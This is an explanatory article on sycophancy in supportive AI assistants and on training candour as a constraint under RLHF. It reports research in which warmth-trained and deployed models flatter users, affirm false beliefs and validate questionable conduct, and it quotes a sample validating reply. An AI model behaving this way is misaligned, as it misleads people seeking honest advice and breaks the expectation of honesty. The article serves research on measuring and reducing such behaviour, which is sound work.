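# Candour as a constraint in training supportive AI assistants

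## Why training for supportiveness can cost candour

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate its user beyond what the evidence supports. Early work mostly measured agreement with users' stated opinions and factual mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Later researchers studied social sycophancy, the excessive validation of a user's feelings, actions or self-image, often where there is no factual answer to check against. This form matters most in assistants that people consult for advice and comfort, because training that makes replies warmer may also make them less candid. One remedy is to train for supportiveness while requiring a minimum level of candour. Whether an assistant needs this requirement depends on how much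 the two goals conflict and what in the training causes the conflict.

### Support, endorsement and candour

Suppose a user writes: "My friend of eight years turned up forty minutes late to my birthday dinner. I've blocked her everywhere. Was I right?"

A validating reply might be, "You were right to put yourself first. You deserve people who show up for you." A kind but candid reply might be, "Waiting for her on a night that mattered to you must have hurt. But from what you describe, ending the friendship over one late arrival seems like too much, and I would hear her side first." A blunt reply might be, "No. You overreacted, and blocking people is childish."

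The kind reply acknowledges what the user feels, while the validating reply endorses her conduct by telling her she was right. A reply can do either without the other, and much of the difficulty in training supportive assistants comes from treating acknowledgement and endorsement as the same thing. Candour means telling the user the assessment that the evidence supports, including anything unwelcome, when she asks for an assessment or when it matters to her. By that definition, the kind and blunt replies are about equally candid about the blocking. The blunt reply also includes an insult, which adds no information about whether she was right. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate. If the message had described years of humiliation, a candid assistant might well have endorsed the break.

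In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turned a similar distinction into a rule with three conditions. The user must express a belief, preference or self-image; the reply must shift towards it; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or omitting a needed correction. Warmth and empathy alone do not meet the last condition. The validating reply above meets all three, since it accepts the user's account and leaves out the obvious question of proportion. The kind reply responds to her hurt but still gives an independent judgement, so it does not count as sycophantic. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, and applying it still requires an annotator to decide what a proper assessment would have contained.

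A supportive assistant can in principle be candid, but supportiveness may be hard to separate from sycophancy in practice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic people judge a chatbot to be.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

The most direct experiment comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly (the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o). They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. GPT-4o produced the examples by rewriting 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style.

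The rewriting prompt matters because a careless one could have put falsehoods into the training text. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, includes the full prompt. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and change only the style, and they listed reassurance and "acknowledging and validating their feelings" among the ways to add warmth. They checked a random sample of 50 warm rewrites by hand, which is enough to catch widespread distortion but could miss a low rate of errors.

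The researchers then asked the warm and original models factual questions. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). A regression that controlled for task and model put the average increase at 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than all of these averages, so 7.43 is the safer figure for plain questions.

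The gap widened when users revealed something about themselves, reaching 11.9 points when they expressed sadness along with the question. When users stated a wrong answer as a belief ("I think the answer is London", to a question about the capital of France), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed an emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues summarize this as warm models being about 40% more likely to affirm incorrect beliefs. The combination matters because a supportive assistant will meet users who are both upset and mistaken.

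Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning of any sort could have had this effect by training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced a weaker and less consistent version of the effect. These controls make warmth the most likely cause, although the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways.

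This experiment differs from the design of a supportive assistant in two ways. First, its questions had verifiable answers, whereas the user who blocked her friend wants a judgement about her conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence of excess affirmation in personal advice, but their main results concern facts. Second, the models learned by imitating warm text rather than by maximizing a score for supportiveness. Maximization could do better or worse, because it can find replies that nobody wrote as an example and can also account for a second objective such as accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose optimizing warmth and accuracy jointly as a possible remedy, but leave open whether this would preserve both.

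### How a learned reward shapes replies

The usual way to maximize such a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect preference pairs: a rater reads a user's message x with two candidate replies and picks the better one or, for an assistant meant to comfort, the more supportive one. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a network that assigns each reply y a number r(x,y). The standard fit follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

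P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only score differences between replies to the same message are meaningful. If the raters judged supportiveness, r is the supportiveness reward.

Training then adjusts the policy π, the model that developers are training, so that its replies earn more reward. A penalty holds it near the reference model π₀, which is a frozen copy of its starting point. The objective is to maximize

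E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E_π is the average over the policy's replies, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same replies. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. When β is small, the policy can move far from the reference model with little penalty, so optimization pressure is high.

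For each message, the policy that solves this problem exactly is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the reference model's replies. In the ideal case, then, RLHF invents nothing. It takes the replies that the reference model could already have given and reweights them in favour of those with high reward.

### When optimization raises agreement

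Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with its users' false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one above; the formulas here use the convention already introduced.) Let g(x,y) equal 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

E_π[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

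where E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and the covariance over the reference model's replies. Since Z(x) is positive, agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief in 10% of its replies, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher than every correction. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 23% at β = 1 and to 45% at β = 0.5. If the reference model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 0.5 would be about 7%. Agreement stays less common after training if it was rare before, which is one reason to expect more trouble with advice, where a model can plausibly answer either way, than with settled facts.

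When optimization is weak (large β), the change is approximately Cov₀(g, r)/β. For a yes-or-no g, this means agreement rises if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections do, which is called the mean-gap condition. Under stronger optimization, comparing averages is not enough, because the exponential gives great weight to rare replies with very high rewards. A few such agreeing replies can raise agreement even when corrections score better on average, and the reverse can also happen. An audit of average rewards could therefore miss a problem that appears only under heavy optimization.

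The formula holds for any bounded measure of a reply, not only for agreement with false beliefs. If a candour score c(x,y) replaces g, average candour falls exactly when candour covaries negatively with the exponentiated supportiveness reward. In the example of the blocked friend, that would happen if the reward model scored endorsement above a gentle statement of doubt. This follows from the algebra, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it on advice.

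Shapira and colleagues trace such a reward gap to raters' comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well and data are plentiful, the mean gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing reply. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in every such pairing, the gap is about 0.4 points. However, a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee that it earns more reward on average. If 90% of the agreeing replies win 60% of the time and the rest, being absurd, win only 1%, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons but earns slightly less reward on average.

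A rater might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies. The troubling motive for a supportiveness reward is that agreement feels supportive, because developers who ask raters which reply is more supportive are asking them to act on that feeling.

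### How common the reward gaps are

To measure such gaps, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored all the replies with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones did no better.

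They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. Instead of full training, they used best-of-N selection, which draws N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means more optimization pressure. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the other prompts. A checkpoint trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its counterpart before RLHF.

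These numbers support a limited claim. On most prompts corrections earned more reward than agreement, and there the same optimization improved accuracy, so RLHF does not reduce candour everywhere. The reward models were also small and trained on overall human preference rather than supportiveness. Shapira and colleagues note that the two sets of replies may have differed in style, so the reward models may have been rewarding an encouraging tone instead of agreement. This is a confound in their study, but it is close to the mechanism by which a supportiveness reward would reduce candour. Such a reward favours encouragement by design, and candour suffers wherever the reference model's encouraging replies also agree with the user. Nobody has yet measured how often they do for a reward fitted to supportiveness alone. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that keeps agreement from rising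 above its starting rate, but they have not tested it in training.

### Sycophancy in deployed assistants

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 because the update had made the model overly flattering and agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. That explanation fits the covariance result well, although a company's explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

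Newer assistants still show the behaviour. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, collecting replies from the consumer apps in April and May 2026. Developers have been replacing models quickly (OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default to GPT-5.5 during the collection), so the figures apply to that spring's products.

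Klem and Peters took their test material from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. A GPT-4o judge marked each reply for validation of the user, indirectness (softened criticism or guidance) and acceptance of the user's framing. A separate test, for moral sycophancy, used 1,000 quarrels, each told once from each side, and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. The table gives each rate first for the programming interface (API) that developers use, then for the consumer app.

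| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% / 96% | 75% / 92% | 63% / 93% | 20% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% / 93% | 33% / 64% | 45% / 60% | 22% / 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% / 89% | 39% / 61% | 63% / 59% | 11% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% / 90% | 40% / 46% | 62% / 63% | 82% / 43% |

Some columns are more reliable than others. Validation can be mere acknowledgement, so a rate of 96% does not mean that ChatGPT endorsed nearly everyone's conduct. The judge also flagged acceptance of the user's framing more often than people did. In a check on 100 replies, it found acceptance in 53%, while two human annotators found it in 31% and 36%. Moral sycophancy avoids both problems because it needs no judge, and because a model that tells each party to the same quarrel that they are not at fault has contradicted itself. By that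 measure, ChatGPT in its app sided with both tellers in 45% of cases.

Most rates were higher in the apps than through the API. The large exception was DeepSeek's moral verdicts, where the rate fell from 82% through the API to 43% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that app instructions asking for a warm manner may explain the higher rates, which would agree with the weaker effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found from instructions alone. However, Klem and Peters's design cannot isolate any single feature of the apps, and the DeepSeek result shows that what a company adds to its app can also lower the rate.

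## Writing candour as a constraint instead of a weighted reward

If a supportiveness reward can make a model less candid, developers need to include candour in the training objective. Suppose they have a candour score, c(x,y), from 0 to 1. They can add this score to the supportiveness reward with a weight, or they can leave the reward unchanged and require the average candour score to reach a minimum. In theory, the two designs are nearly the same. The case for the minimum is mostly practical, because developers do not know the right weight in advance.

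### The two objectives

The weighted design maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] + w · E_π[c(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where w is a number that developers choose before training and then leave alone. Most teams that train on several rewards at once work this way. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a standard approach, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes weights set by hand and kept fixed throughout training as common practice for large models.

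*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests a weighted penalty for empathetic assistants, which would measure how closely the emotion in a reply resembles the emotion in the message and subtract 0.1 times any similarity above 0.3 from the reward. Both numbers are theoretical starting points, not experimental results. The penalty also targets emotional mirroring, which is closer to acknowledgement than to endorsement. The kind reply to the user who blocked her friend could lose points for recognizing that she was hurt, while an unemotional "You were right" might lose none.

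The constrained design maximizes

E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E_π[c(x,y)] ≥ b,

where b is the candour floor and the averages run over messages as well as replies. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyse a problem of exactly this form, with the welfare of a protected group in the place of candour. They point out that the guarantee covers only the average, so any single reply may fall below the floor.

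Reinforcement-learning researchers model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes states, takes actions and collects reward while keeping the totals of one or more other quantities within set limits. For an assistant that answers one message at a time, the message is the state, the whole reply is the only action, and the quantity to be limited is the shortfall in candour.

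### Solving the constrained problem

The standard method puts a price on the constraint. Let λ ≥ 0 be that price, which is the multiplier, and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · (E_π[c] − b).

Suppose a developer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy misses the floor, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the floor, the opponent's best choice is to make the last term zero, which leaves the original objective. The developer's best choice against this opponent is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

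The opponent can also move first without changing the answer, because the objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities and the floor is linear in them. This requires Slater's condition, that at least one policy strictly exceeds the floor. The problem then has exactly one optimal policy.

Letting λ come first makes the problem easy. Once λ has a value, −λb is a constant, and what remains is the ordinary RLHF objective with r + λc in place of r. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy applies directly:

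π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + λ · c(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

with Z_λ(x) defined as before for the new reward. Substituting this policy into L leaves a function of λ alone, known as the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − λ · b.

The function's slope is the policy's average candour minus the floor. The function is convex, so its lowest point is where average candour equals the floor, or at λ = 0 if candour already exceeds the floor there. Training can search for that point by raising λ when average candour is below the floor and lowering it, though never below zero, when average candour is above it. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the rule is λ ← max{0, λ + η · (b − E[c])}, where λ starts at zero and η is the step size.

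Raising the multiplier λ increases average candour. The rate of increase is the variance of the candour score among the policy's replies to the same message, averaged over messages and divided by β. If every reply the model might give to a message is equally evasive, the variance for that message is zero, and no value of λ will make the replies to it more candid.

At the solution, the optimal multiplier λ* and the optimal policy π* satisfy

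λ* · (E_π*[c] − b) = 0,

a condition called complementary slackness. Either the floor is binding, and average candour equals b exactly, or λ* is zero. When candour is above b, the floor is slack and the model behaves as if nobody had set one.

The multiplier also measures the trade-off between candour and the objective. Let V(b) be the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach under floor b. Then dV/db = −λ*, so raising the floor by a small amount lowers the best attainable value by λ* times that amount. This loss is entirely in supportiveness unless the objective includes a KL penalty, in which case part of it may come from a larger divergence from the reference model.

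### A worked example with three replies

We can give each of the three replies to the user who blocked her friend an invented supportiveness reward r and candour score c. Written as (r, c), the validating reply scores (1.0, 0), the kind and candid reply (0.8, 0.8), and the blunt reply (0.2, 1.0). The kind reply scores slightly below the blunt one on candour because its softer wording is a little easier to misread.

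Without a KL penalty, the weighted design picks the reply with the highest r + w·c. That is the validating reply for weights below 0.25, the kind reply between 0.25 and 3, and the blunt reply above 3. At exactly 0.25, the validating reply, the kind reply and every mixture of the two tie at 1.0. A candour floor of 0.4 instead gives a single best policy, which uses the validating and kind replies half the time each, for an average candour of 0.4 and an average supportiveness of 0.9.

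A floor on average candour lets a model give some people the validating reply if others get the kind one, even though this doesn't help the people who were only validated. A developer who dislikes this result has to raise the floor or apply it differently.

In the example, each increase in candour takes away more supportiveness when the floor is high. Raising the floor from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers supportiveness from 0.9 to 0.875, a loss of 0.25 per unit of candour. Above 0.8, measured candour can rise only if blunt, insulting replies replace kind ones, and the loss is 3 per unit, twelve times as much.

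A KL penalty smooths these jumps. Suppose the reference model gives each reply a third of the time and β = 0.2. The formula for π_λ then yields these rounded figures:

| λ | Validating | Kind and candid | Blunt | Mean candour | Mean supportiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 48% | 48% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4% | 84% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

A candour floor of 0.2 would not bind, since the model reaches 0.23 with no weight on candour. A floor of 0.4 would bind, with a multiplier of about 0.23. The blunt reply becomes more common as λ rises, even though the kind reply has a higher total score at every value of λ in the table.

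### If the optimum is the same, what does a floor add?

The obvious objection is that the constrained design is equivalent to a weighted reward. The policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes r + w·c, less the KL penalty, when w = λ*. In the example, a developer who fixed w at about 0.23 would get the same model as one who set the floor at 0.4. Conversely, every fixed weight produces some level of candour and gives the best policy for a floor at that level. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) includes a proof of the same equivalence for another constraint on a KL-penalized objective, which limits how far the mix of perspectives in a model's replies can differ from a target mix.

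The objection is correct about the optimum, but nobody knows λ* before training. Its value depends on the scales of both scores, β, what the reference model tends to say and which messages users send. The floor depends only on the candour score and how much candour the developers want. If a score of 0.4 means that 40% of replies include the needed assessment, people can discuss whether 40% is enough, but they can't judge a weight of 0.23 without seeing the resulting model.

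That advantage disappears if the score has no fixed meaning. Latham and Moharrami note that a score fitted only to comparisons between replies has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every reply's score for a given message leaves the comparisons unchanged. That constant can still change whether the average score meets the floor, so developers have to calibrate the candour score before they can state the floor in units of behaviour.

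Experiments outside language models show how hard it can be to find the right weight. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes training a neural network to use at most half of its parameters. Finding a penalty coefficient that met this target took seven full training runs. In a second experiment, a small classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. Fifteen of the same 20 numbers did when used as step sizes for a multiplier. The constrained classifier reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the model trained with the closest fixed coefficient.

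Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable coefficient. Theirs is a position paper, and its tasks are small enough that a repeat run takes seconds or minutes. Each extra run is expensive for a large language model, which strengthens the argument, but the multiplier may also behave less well at that scale.

A floor requires the same average candour even when something else in the training changes. Suppose the developers in the three-reply example retrain their supportiveness model and every reward doubles, to 2.0, 1.6 and 0.4. With a fixed weight of 0.25, average candour falls from 0.42 to 0.22, slightly below its level under the old rewards with no weight at all. With a floor of 0.4, the multiplier would rise to about 0.5 and average candour would stay at 0.4. More realistic changes also alter how much candour a fixed weight produces, because the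 model's own replies shift during training and a new batch of messages may contain more people who want to hear that they were right.

The floor also limits how far training raises candour. Under a fixed weight of 1, the model in the table moves to an average of 0.79 and gives the blunt reply 11% of the time, even if 0.4 would have satisfied its developers. When λ is a multiplier instead of a fixed weight, it falls as soon as candour exceeds the floor. If the floor is binding, λ stays above zero because some weight is needed to keep candour from dropping below the floor, but training no longer pushes candour above the level the developers set. This matters if high candour scores come partly from harshness, or from quirks of the scoring model unrelated to candour.

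A constraint also makes it more obvious when a team lowers its standards. Ramirez and colleagues observe that reducing a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning, while reducing a stated minimum plainly relaxes the requirement. Outsiders can also check a model against a published minimum, which they can't do with a coefficient.

The equivalence is also less certain for real models than for the idealized policy. The derivation assumes that training can assign any probability to any reply. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that a neural network can represent only some of the policies this assumption allows, and that the objective is no longer concave in the network's parameters.

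A weighted reward can miss the best reply that meets a floor. Suppose that, in the three-reply example, the kind reply scored only (0.5, 0.4) and the model had to give the same reply every time. Under a floor of 0.4, the kind reply would be the best choice, since the validating reply fails and the blunt one is less supportive. But no weight selects the kind reply, because the validating reply has the highest weighted total when w is below 0.8 and the blunt reply has the highest when w is above 0.8. Language models can mix their replies, so they are not this restricted, and it is hard to say how often such gaps occur in practice. A multiplier does not automatically solve the problem either. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain multiplier updates fail to converge on a simple mathematical example of this kind, and that the method needs extra damping.

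### When a fixed weight is the better choice

Some goals have no natural minimum. If a team would always accept a little less warmth for a little more candour, at about the same rate, then a weight describes their preference and a floor would set an arbitrary minimum. Ramirez and colleagues make the same exception for soft preferences and for proxy measures without a clear threshold. A candour score that ranks replies well but has no calibrated scale is such a proxy.

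A fixed weight is also safer when the floor may not be feasible. If training cannot reach a policy that satisfies the floor, the multiplier keeps rising and supportiveness hardly affects the objective. A fixed weight still produces a usable model, though perhaps a disappointing compromise. A team that has already completed a constrained run and wants to repeat it with the same data, score models and KL penalty can reuse the final multiplier as a fixed weight instead of updating it during training.

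The extra computation is a weaker reason to prefer a weighted reward. In two small experiments, Ramirez and colleagues found that updating the multipliers added about 5% and under 2% to training time. For an assistant, scoring candour takes more resources than updating multipliers, and both designs require it.

### Safe RLHF as the template

The best-known use of a constraint in training language models is for harmlessness rather than candour. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximized a learned reward for helpfulness subject to a limit on a learned cost for harmful content. A ceiling on cost is equivalent to a floor on its negative, so the same mathematics can set a floor on candour. They learned the reward and cost from separate human judgements, limited the average cost because they could not guarantee the limit for every reply, and adjusted the Lagrange multiplier as a moving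 average of the cost rose or fell. Researchers still start from this formulation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it with an explicit KL penalty and lists several successors that replace the average limit with stronger guarantees.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. Human raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise comparisons into ratings, human raters placed the final model 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. In the third round the model was already safe enough, and training mostly held harmlessness steady while helpfulness rose, as should happen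 with a multiplier once the model meets its limit.

These results reflect the whole procedure, not just the constraint. In every round, Dai and colleagues collected new human judgements and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also tightened the limit and added red-team prompts, which researchers had written to draw harmful replies from the current model. A fixed weight with three rounds of fresh data might also have greatly reduced the rate of harmful replies.

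In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues compared a constraint with fixed weights more directly. They trained models on the helpfulness reward minus the cost multiplied by a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with Alpaca's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the constrained model still beat them.

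Some fixed weight should have matched the constrained model, because the two methods are equivalent at the optimum. The search may have missed that weight, since it tried only seven values across four orders of magnitude. A neural network may also learn a different policy when the weight changes during training than when it stays constant. The extreme weights had a further disadvantage, because a weight of 100 makes the combined score so large that an unchanged KL penalty hardly restrains the model. Safe RLHF avoids this by dividing the combined score by 1 + λ. The experiment is good evidence that one constrained run can beat a coarse search over weights, but it does not rule out that a careful search would have done as well.

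The study is also old for this field, as its base model comes from the first LLaMA generation of early 2023. The study covers only single exchanges, whereas people seeking support often talk to an assistant at length.

Harmlessness is probably easier to treat as a constraint than candour. A model can satisfy a limit on harm by refusing to answer, which only requires it to recognize a dangerous request. Refusing does not satisfy a constraint on candour. To tell the user that blocking her friend was out of proportion, the model must first form a sound view of what happened, and the multiplier that enforces the constraint cannot provide that view.

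### Later comparisons of weights and constraints

Later work on harmlessness has not clearly shown whether fixed or adaptive multipliers work better. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They first trained models with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and these already compared well with existing methods. They then continued training the model with the multiplier of 2 while letting the multiplier adapt, which considerably improved its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in under an hour.

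Adaptation alone may not explain the gain, since the adaptive version also had extra training and a cost model that the fixed versions lacked. The final Safe RLHF model from 2023 still scored higher than any of the new models on one of the two test sets. That comparison may favour the Safe RLHF model, because Du and colleagues scored the replies with reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team built.

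The strongest evidence against an adaptive multiplier comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They kept the limit on average cost but replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the model exceeds the limit. For candour, the corresponding objective would be

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − w · max(0, b − E_π[c]).

Unlike a weighted reward, the penalty vanishes once candour reaches the floor, so the developer needs a weight w that is large enough rather than exactly right. In the three-reply example without a KL penalty, a floor of 0.4 and any w above 0.25 give the right answer, an even mixture of validating and kind replies.

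Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and preferred it about 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model with one trained on direct labels of safe and unsafe replies, and they present evidence that the old cost model often reacted to alarming words in harmless text. That change may explain the better scores more than the fixed penalty does. They also tried several penalty weights before choosing one, so the method still required some tuning. The method keeps an explicit limit, so the result is evidence against updating a multiplier during training but not against setting a floor.

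For sycophancy itself, the closest derivation is Shapira and colleagues' correction, which keeps agreement from rising during training. The reference model's own behaviour sets the floor. They look for the policy that meets this requirement while staying nearest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, and the solution again has the form of the original reward minus a multiplier times an indicator of agreement. Each message has its own multiplier if the requirement applies to every message, but a requirement on the average needs only one.

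Shapira and colleagues report that experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in 2024 supported a single penalty of this kind. This is encouraging for candour, but it supports penalizing agreement in general and does not show that an adaptive multiplier beats a well-chosen weight. The correction also depends on a detector that reliably identifies, during training, whether a reply agrees with a false belief. Such a detector is much harder to build for advice about a broken friendship, where no answer key exists.

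## Building a candour score

To set a candour floor, developers need a score that measures whether a reply is candid enough, not only whether it is more candid than another. The score must also ignore warmth, because penalising kind replies would push the model towards bluntness. An ordinary reward model has neither property by default. Most methods for obtaining them come from work on harmlessness or factual sycophancy.

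### Giving the score a meaningful zero

Suppose raters compare the candour of three replies to the user who blocked her friend, and all three tell her she was right. One reply will still win most of its comparisons, perhaps because it mentions that people sometimes run late, and a Bradley-Terry model will give it the highest score. That score could be 4 or −4, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

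Dai and colleagues solved this problem for harm in Safe RLHF by collecting a label for each reply as well as a comparison between replies. The same method works for candour. Let a(x,y) be a raw score, y⁺ the reply that raters find more candid and y⁻ the other one. Let z be +1 for a reply they label "candid enough" and −1 for one they label "not candid enough". The loss is

L = −E[log σ(a(x,y⁺) − a(x,y⁻))] − E[log σ(z⁺ · a(x,y⁺)) + log σ(z⁻ · a(x,y⁻))].

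The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a classification loss, which pushes the scores of passing replies above zero and those of failing replies below it.

When y⁺ passes and y⁻ fails, raw scores of 3 and 1 give the same comparison loss as scores of 1 and −1, about 0.13. The classification loss is 1.36 for 3 and 1 but 0.63 for 1 and −1, so training lowers both scores until zero falls between them. If both replies fail, scores of −1 and −3 give a classification loss of 0.36, compared with 1.63 for 1 and −1. The model can therefore learn that one evasive reply is better than another and that neither is good enough.

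Dai and colleagues justify the extra term by imagining a reply that lies exactly on the boundary and scores zero. A passing reply should beat it, and a failing reply should lose to it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating it is σ(a(x,y)). The candour score c(x,y) = σ(a(x,y)) therefore lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that a rater would call the reply candid enough. The average of c estimates the share of replies that pass.

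Safe RLHF averages the raw score instead, which lets one extreme reply make up for several failures. Four replies with raw scores of −1 and one with a score of 6 average 0.4, which is above zero, although only one of the five passes. The average of c for the same replies is 0.41. This average is reliable only if c is calibrated, meaning that raters pass about 70% of the replies with c near 0.7. Developers can check this on labels they kept out of training and rescale the raw score if necessary.

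Labels alone would also set the zero point, but Dai and colleagues found that using a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less effectively. They argue that comparisons set the direction of training and labels determine when it should stop. Their cost models ranked pairs correctly about 75% of the time in each of the three rounds. Accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe label was 95.62% in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after the researchers had added red-team prompts. An error rate of that size matters for a floor because, if a candour classifier were wrong 15% of the time on both labels, a perfectly candid model would appear to pass only 85% of the time.

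### Asking about one quality at a time

In Safe RLHF, raters first judged whether each reply was safe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate annotations but less than 80% of the overall ones. Training on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

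A rater asked which reply is better overall has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and different raters decide differently. Raters should have the same difficulty weighing supportiveness against candour, so separate questions are probably the right choice there too. The benefit may differ in size, however. These figures concern helpfulness and safety, and the gain was only five to seven points on a measure where raters choosing at random between two replies would agree about half the time. The safety raters also had 14 written categories to guide them.

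For a supportive assistant, one question could be "Which reply shows more understanding of what the person feels?" and the other could be "Which reply gives the person a more accurate picture of the situation?" The first question avoids the word "supportive" because raters might take it as a reason to prefer agreement.

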